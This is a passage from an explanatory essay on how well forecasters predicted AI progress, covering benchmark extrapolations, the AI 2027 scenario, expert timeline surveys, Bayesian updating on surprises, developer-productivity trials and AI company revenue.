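But this calculation benefits from hindsight. The record was only 2% until o3 came out, a few weeks after the benchmark. If the year's progress starts from o3's 24%, the rise in log-odds is less than 0.8, and repeating that rise gives a forecast of only 60%. The 24% is also uncertain. OpenAI measured it, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that the company used a different method and possibly a different subset of problems. Starting instead from 18.7%, Epoch AI's own highest score for o3, gives a forecast of 67%.

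The choice of baseline therefore matters more here than the choice of scale. With a baseline of 24%, adding the same number of points again gives 57%, almost the same as the log-odds method. The close match between 96% and 94% is partly a coincidence, because the 94% figure almost certainly comes from the repaired test.

The other benchmarks also moved at different rates. Measured from the record scores after o3, the odds of a correct answer rose in 2025 by about 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, 2.2-fold on FrontierMath and more than eightfold on Cybench and OSWorld, though OSWorld's tasks also changed during the year. Using log-odds helps explain why people guess too low when scores are low, and why they might guess too high on a test like SWE-bench Verified, where the record was already above 70%, but it doesn't show how fast scores will rise.

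### Famous unsolved problems

The largest error of the period was about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences answered a survey about the future of AI. Todd reports that their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those seven problems in 2000 as the most important open questions in mathematics, and people had solved only one of them. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved another in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, it came about 28 years earlier than the median estimate. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

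LEAP's panellists expected this sooner than the researchers did, but still not in 2026. Their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem was about 20% by 2030, and the experts' median was 60% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognises the solution, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. He therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030.

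Todd gave 7% for December 2027 and calls this "woefully off". It probably was, as a prediction of what AI could do. But two years from September 2026 is September 2028, which is after the date he forecast for, so under those rules the question should still resolve as "no" and the 7% will get a good score.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey despite overestimating progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra also predicted revenue of $17 billion. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the coming year on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

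One forecast concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The record was then just under five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

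Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra decided that her forecast of 24 hours was far too low and now expected more than 100 hours by December. Her earlier forecast had not yet been proven wrong, since 12 hours is less than 24. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that the model could not complete.

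Cotra's explanation in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) shows how much a forecast depends on the period it extrapolates from. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Continuing that trend from five hours gives about 16 hours by the end of 2026. The faster trend since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the trend of 2025 alone gives 54. Cotra had mostly relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year and then added a little.

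In an August post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra reviewed ten other predictions, using two AI models for much of the checking. Cotra had given each of five tasks an 80% chance of being something AI could do by the end of the year. AI had finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a passable visual novel (a simple story game). It seemed close to making a short film with a coherent plot, but nobody had clearly shown that it could organise a child's birthday party. Cotra had given each of the other five tasks a 20% chance. AI had arguably managed one of them, producing research worthy of a top mathematics journal, but was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding.

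That makes about four successes out of ten. Cotra's probabilities imply five by the end of December, so AI had achieved four-fifths of the expected number in about three-fifths of the time. This fits Cotra's estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, though the comparison depends on a few judgement calls.

Much of the surprise was in mathematics. Cotra had also forecast a score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, which combines dozens of benchmarks, up from 154. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, close to Cotra's forecast, but 170 for mathematics. The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath's fourth tier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If the repaired version counts, that result is in a range, 90% or more in 2026, that had only a 4% chance according to early odds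 on a prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*.

### AI 2027, a scenario that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a detailed story of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Two of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (a forecaster in the 2021 contest), compared its numbers with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of the story takes about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months.

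SWE-bench Verified was one of the measures that rose more slowly than the scenario predicted, and it had also risen more slowly than the AI Digest respondents predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

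The 65% is an average over categories, such as revenue or computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the authors consider this a worse guide. Part of the shortfall also arises because they now think AI was speeding up AI research less in early 2025 than they had believed. As a result, their estimate of the speedup at the end of that year is about where the scenario began.

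Todd still counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and points out that it describes the course of events its authors thought single most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Progress at 65% or 75% of the scenario's pace therefore shows that the scenario was too fast, but does not by itself show that the median forecasts were too.

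## Whether the errors justified earlier dates for human-level AI

### How far the dates moved

AI Impacts, a research project, asks people who publish at the main AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by about 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after ChatGPT's release, the 50% date was 2047. The second survey covered six conferences instead of two and had about four times as many respondents, so the groups weren't quite the same. The question's wording affected the forecasts more than the survey year did. When AI Impacts asked the 2023 group about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, whereas the dates from the two surveys differed by 13 years. On Metaculus, the crowd's median date for the first general AI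 system was about fifty years away in 2020 and less than ten years away by early 2025.

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Without that condition, the year by which experts saw a 50% chance would be later, probably in the late 2050s.

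The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects human-level AI much sooner. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Since January, Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely that a further milestone would be reached in 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

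Some of these forecasters gave benchmark surprises as a reason for earlier dates. Lifland, whose median in 2022 was about 2050, said that the MATH result, Kokotajlo's work and second thoughts about earlier doubts had brought it forward. In April 2026 the group's main reason was that METR's time horizon had been doubling faster than they expected, though they also mentioned the popularity of coding agents. In November the main reason was an estimate of research speed rather than a test score. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

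### What a surprise should change

Suppose a forecaster thinks there's a 20% chance that AI progress is fast and an 80% chance that it's slow. An AI then gets a surprisingly high test score, which had a 50% chance of happening if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it's slow. These numbers are invented, but the method is standard. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching chance of the score gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for fast and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for slow. The forecaster should now believe that progress is fast with probability 0.10/(0.10 + 0.08), or about 56%.

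If human-level AI is 15 years away under fast progress and 40 years away under slow progress, the expected wait before the surprising test result was 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 40 = 35 years. After that one result, it is about 26 years, or nine years shorter.

But if test scores have less to do with human-level AI, and fast progress on them shortens the wait only to 35 years, the same result reduces the expected wait from 39 years to about 37. Belief in fast progress rises by 36 percentage points in both cases. The change in the expected wait is that rise multiplied by the difference between the slow and fast waits, which is 25 years in the earlier case and 5 in this one. Two people can therefore agree on how surprising a score was and still disagree about whether it matters for when human-level AI will arrive.

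LEAP's forecasts suggest that many people see only a loose connection between AI's progress on software tasks and the broad milestone. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028 and to reach the broad milestone in 2047. The median expert's dates were 2030 and 2050. Someone with those views could be wrong by several years about software tasks without needing to change the later date much.

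The AI Futures Project applies the same reasoning with a computer model that simulates many possible futures. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that METR's estimate implied AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and kept only the simulations that matched this in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median date moved later.

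Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. METR's figure is rough, though, and it wouldn't be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Lifland and colleagues were also still trying to work out why the model had been wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about its next prediction. But they also used several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

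### Surprises that people could have seen coming

In *Language models surprised us*, published by Planned Obsolescence in 2023, Ajeya Cotra argued that AI progress had surprised experts. Cotra cited the missed forecasts on MATH and MMLU and the answers to AI Impacts' questions about particular achievements. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort around 2026, but it did so in 2021. In mid-2022 they thought AI was years from being able to write a high-school history essay, but it took months. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others.

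The forecasts are better evidence than the testimony, because people who were surprised have more reason to say so than people who weren't. The forecasts also show errors in both directions. Researchers in 2016 expected faster progress in games and robotics than occurred. This matters for timelines because some definitions of human-level AI include physical work and others, such as LEAP's, exclude it. Errors in forecasts about essay writing are therefore a better reason to bring forward the date for office work than the date for physical work such as plumbing.

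Cotra expected more surprises, partly because forecasters seemed to be badly underestimating spending. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. Cotra thought the largest run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

However, forecasters who expect more surprises can adjust their dates before those surprises arrive. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that forecasts should already account for progress people can foresee. The essay is about the risk of catastrophe, but the rule applies to dates too. In the invented example, the forecaster gave the high score an 18% chance in advance. The expected wait falls to 26 years if the high score happens and rises to about 37 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, these average 35 years, which was the forecaster's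 original estimate.

A good forecaster can still predict the direction of the next change, as Carlsmith shows. Suppose you are 80% sure that GPT-6 will be frighteningly clever, and you'd put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your risk estimate today should be 42%. It will probably rise, but only by eight points, and there's a 20% chance that it will fall by 32. It would be a mistake to say 10% today if you know you would say 50% after seeing GPT-6.

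So a person who expected test scores to climb quickly, and still thought human-level AI was decades away, had no reason to change the date when the scores climbed. Most of the benchmark results in the 2025 AI Digest survey also gave no reason to change dates, since the median forecasts were about right. But anyone who expects next year's results to bring their dates forward on average should bring them forward now. This is hard to do in practice. Cotra predicted in 2023 that experts would be surprised again, but still titled a 2026 post "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)".

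Carlsmith also warns against keeping an old estimate just to be consistent. In 2021, Carlsmith put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, then more than doubled it soon afterwards. Under the rule, a doubling should have had less than a 50% chance of happening. Carlsmith concluded that the first number had probably been too low, and that it was "best to just say oops".

### Were there enough questions?

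In 2022 a reader suggested to Lifland that human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected, because all the forecasts seemed to be wrong in the same direction. Lifland replied that people shouldn't change their views too much because of so few data points. MATH and MMLU seemed to Lifland more relevant than the average AI question on Metaculus, but not by enough to strongly outweigh the wider record there, in which forecasters had, if anything, overestimated progress.

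The small number of questions matters more because the results were related. In the invented example, a second, independent surprise of the same strength would raise belief in fast progress from 56% to 86% and cut the wait to about 18 years. The misses on MATH and MMLU weren't fully independent, so the second one adds less evidence.

Selection can weaken the evidence further. Suppose there were ten independent benchmarks, each with the same chances as before, and people talked only about one that had surprised them. Under slow progress, the chance of at least one surprise among the ten would still be 65%. Hearing about it should therefore raise belief in fast progress only from 20% to about 28%.

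This is a good objection to how people remember the 2022 results, but a weaker one to the results themselves. Steinhardt's group chose the benchmarks in advance and reported all four, including the robustness test on which progress was slower than forecast. However, the group chose tests that were difficult for models at the time, which left plenty of room for scores to exceed the forecasts.

The Metaculus record is a better check because it covers many more questions. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. In 2023, Open Philanthropy published a second analysis, of a tournament it had paid for. By then, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. Taken together, the forecasts showed no bias in either direction.

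When the analyst split the questions by subject, forecasters turned out to have underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of new research papers. They had perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market values. Some of these questions had little to do with AI's abilities. The supercomputers in one computing question mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in a given six months depends on conference deadlines.

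The overall average is therefore a poor guide to whether people underestimate what AI can do, though it shows that AI forecasters don't always guess low. The split by subject makes it less likely that the misses on MATH and MMLU were just bad luck, because the same kind of error appeared in a separate set of questions. However, these forecasts weren't very good in general, and about 30% of them did worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range.

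### Do test scores measure useful work?

The most important objection is that benchmarks may be the wrong thing to extrapolate. As Epoch AI points out, a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, if they doubt that benchmarks are good evidence about human-level AI. This is an important difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind.

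In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) argued that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, and that revenue is a better trend to follow. Erdil estimated that jobs that could be done remotely pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, kept growing exponentially, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. But growth this fast usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then the growth rate fell about tenfold. Allowing for a slowdown, Erdil's median for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten.

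METR's trial of AI coding tools gave this view some support. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. Machine-learning experts predicted that AI would shorten the work by 38%, economists by 39%, and the programmers themselves by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

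Around the same time, the best AI systems were solving more than 70% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. So experts could underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate its usefulness in the same few years. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply underestimate AI, and it suggests that the wait in the invented example may be closer to 35 years than to 15.

The trial is narrow evidence, though. These programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and an assistant helps least when a person already knows the project well. With only 16 programmers, the slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

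METR began a follow-up in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part before, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For the new recruits, the saving was 4%. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect, but METR (2026) thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The follow-up is weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, but programmers who turn down paid work to keep using AI probably benefit from it.

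The revenue results are a bigger problem for long timelines, because revenue was the measure Erdil preferred. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026. At one doubling a year, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2034, after about seven and a half more doublings. Erdil's calculation used Nvidia's sales instead, and the expected slowdown may still come. Todd forecast $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, but thinks this may prove too high. But growth so far, almost fivefold in 2025, has been much faster than a forecaster with a 20-year median should have expected, and it's better evidence for earlier dates than any of the misses on MATH or MMLU.

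In mathematics, high test scores did lead to useful work. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematics may be a special case, since a computer can check a proof but not a marketing plan or a difficult conversation with a client. As Todd and most other forecasters had predicted, AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment.

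One can also accept the objection about useful work and still expect human-level AI soon. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, says that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in real jobs. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI may speed up the research that would fix this.

Erdil's own dates have become much earlier. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil's median for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away, or about 2063. Cotra said 13 years and Kokotajlo said four. By April 2025, Erdil's date for a similar milestone was about 2045. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040, as of November 2026. Most of the change therefore came before the revenue and mathematics results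 of 2026.

In that debate, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself explosively within three years, using roughly the computing power already available. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil described this as their main disagreement, and better forecasts of test scores would do little to settle it. In 2025 Erdil said he was doubtful because AI research also needs experiments and real-world data, and because a researcher's job is much messier than a test.
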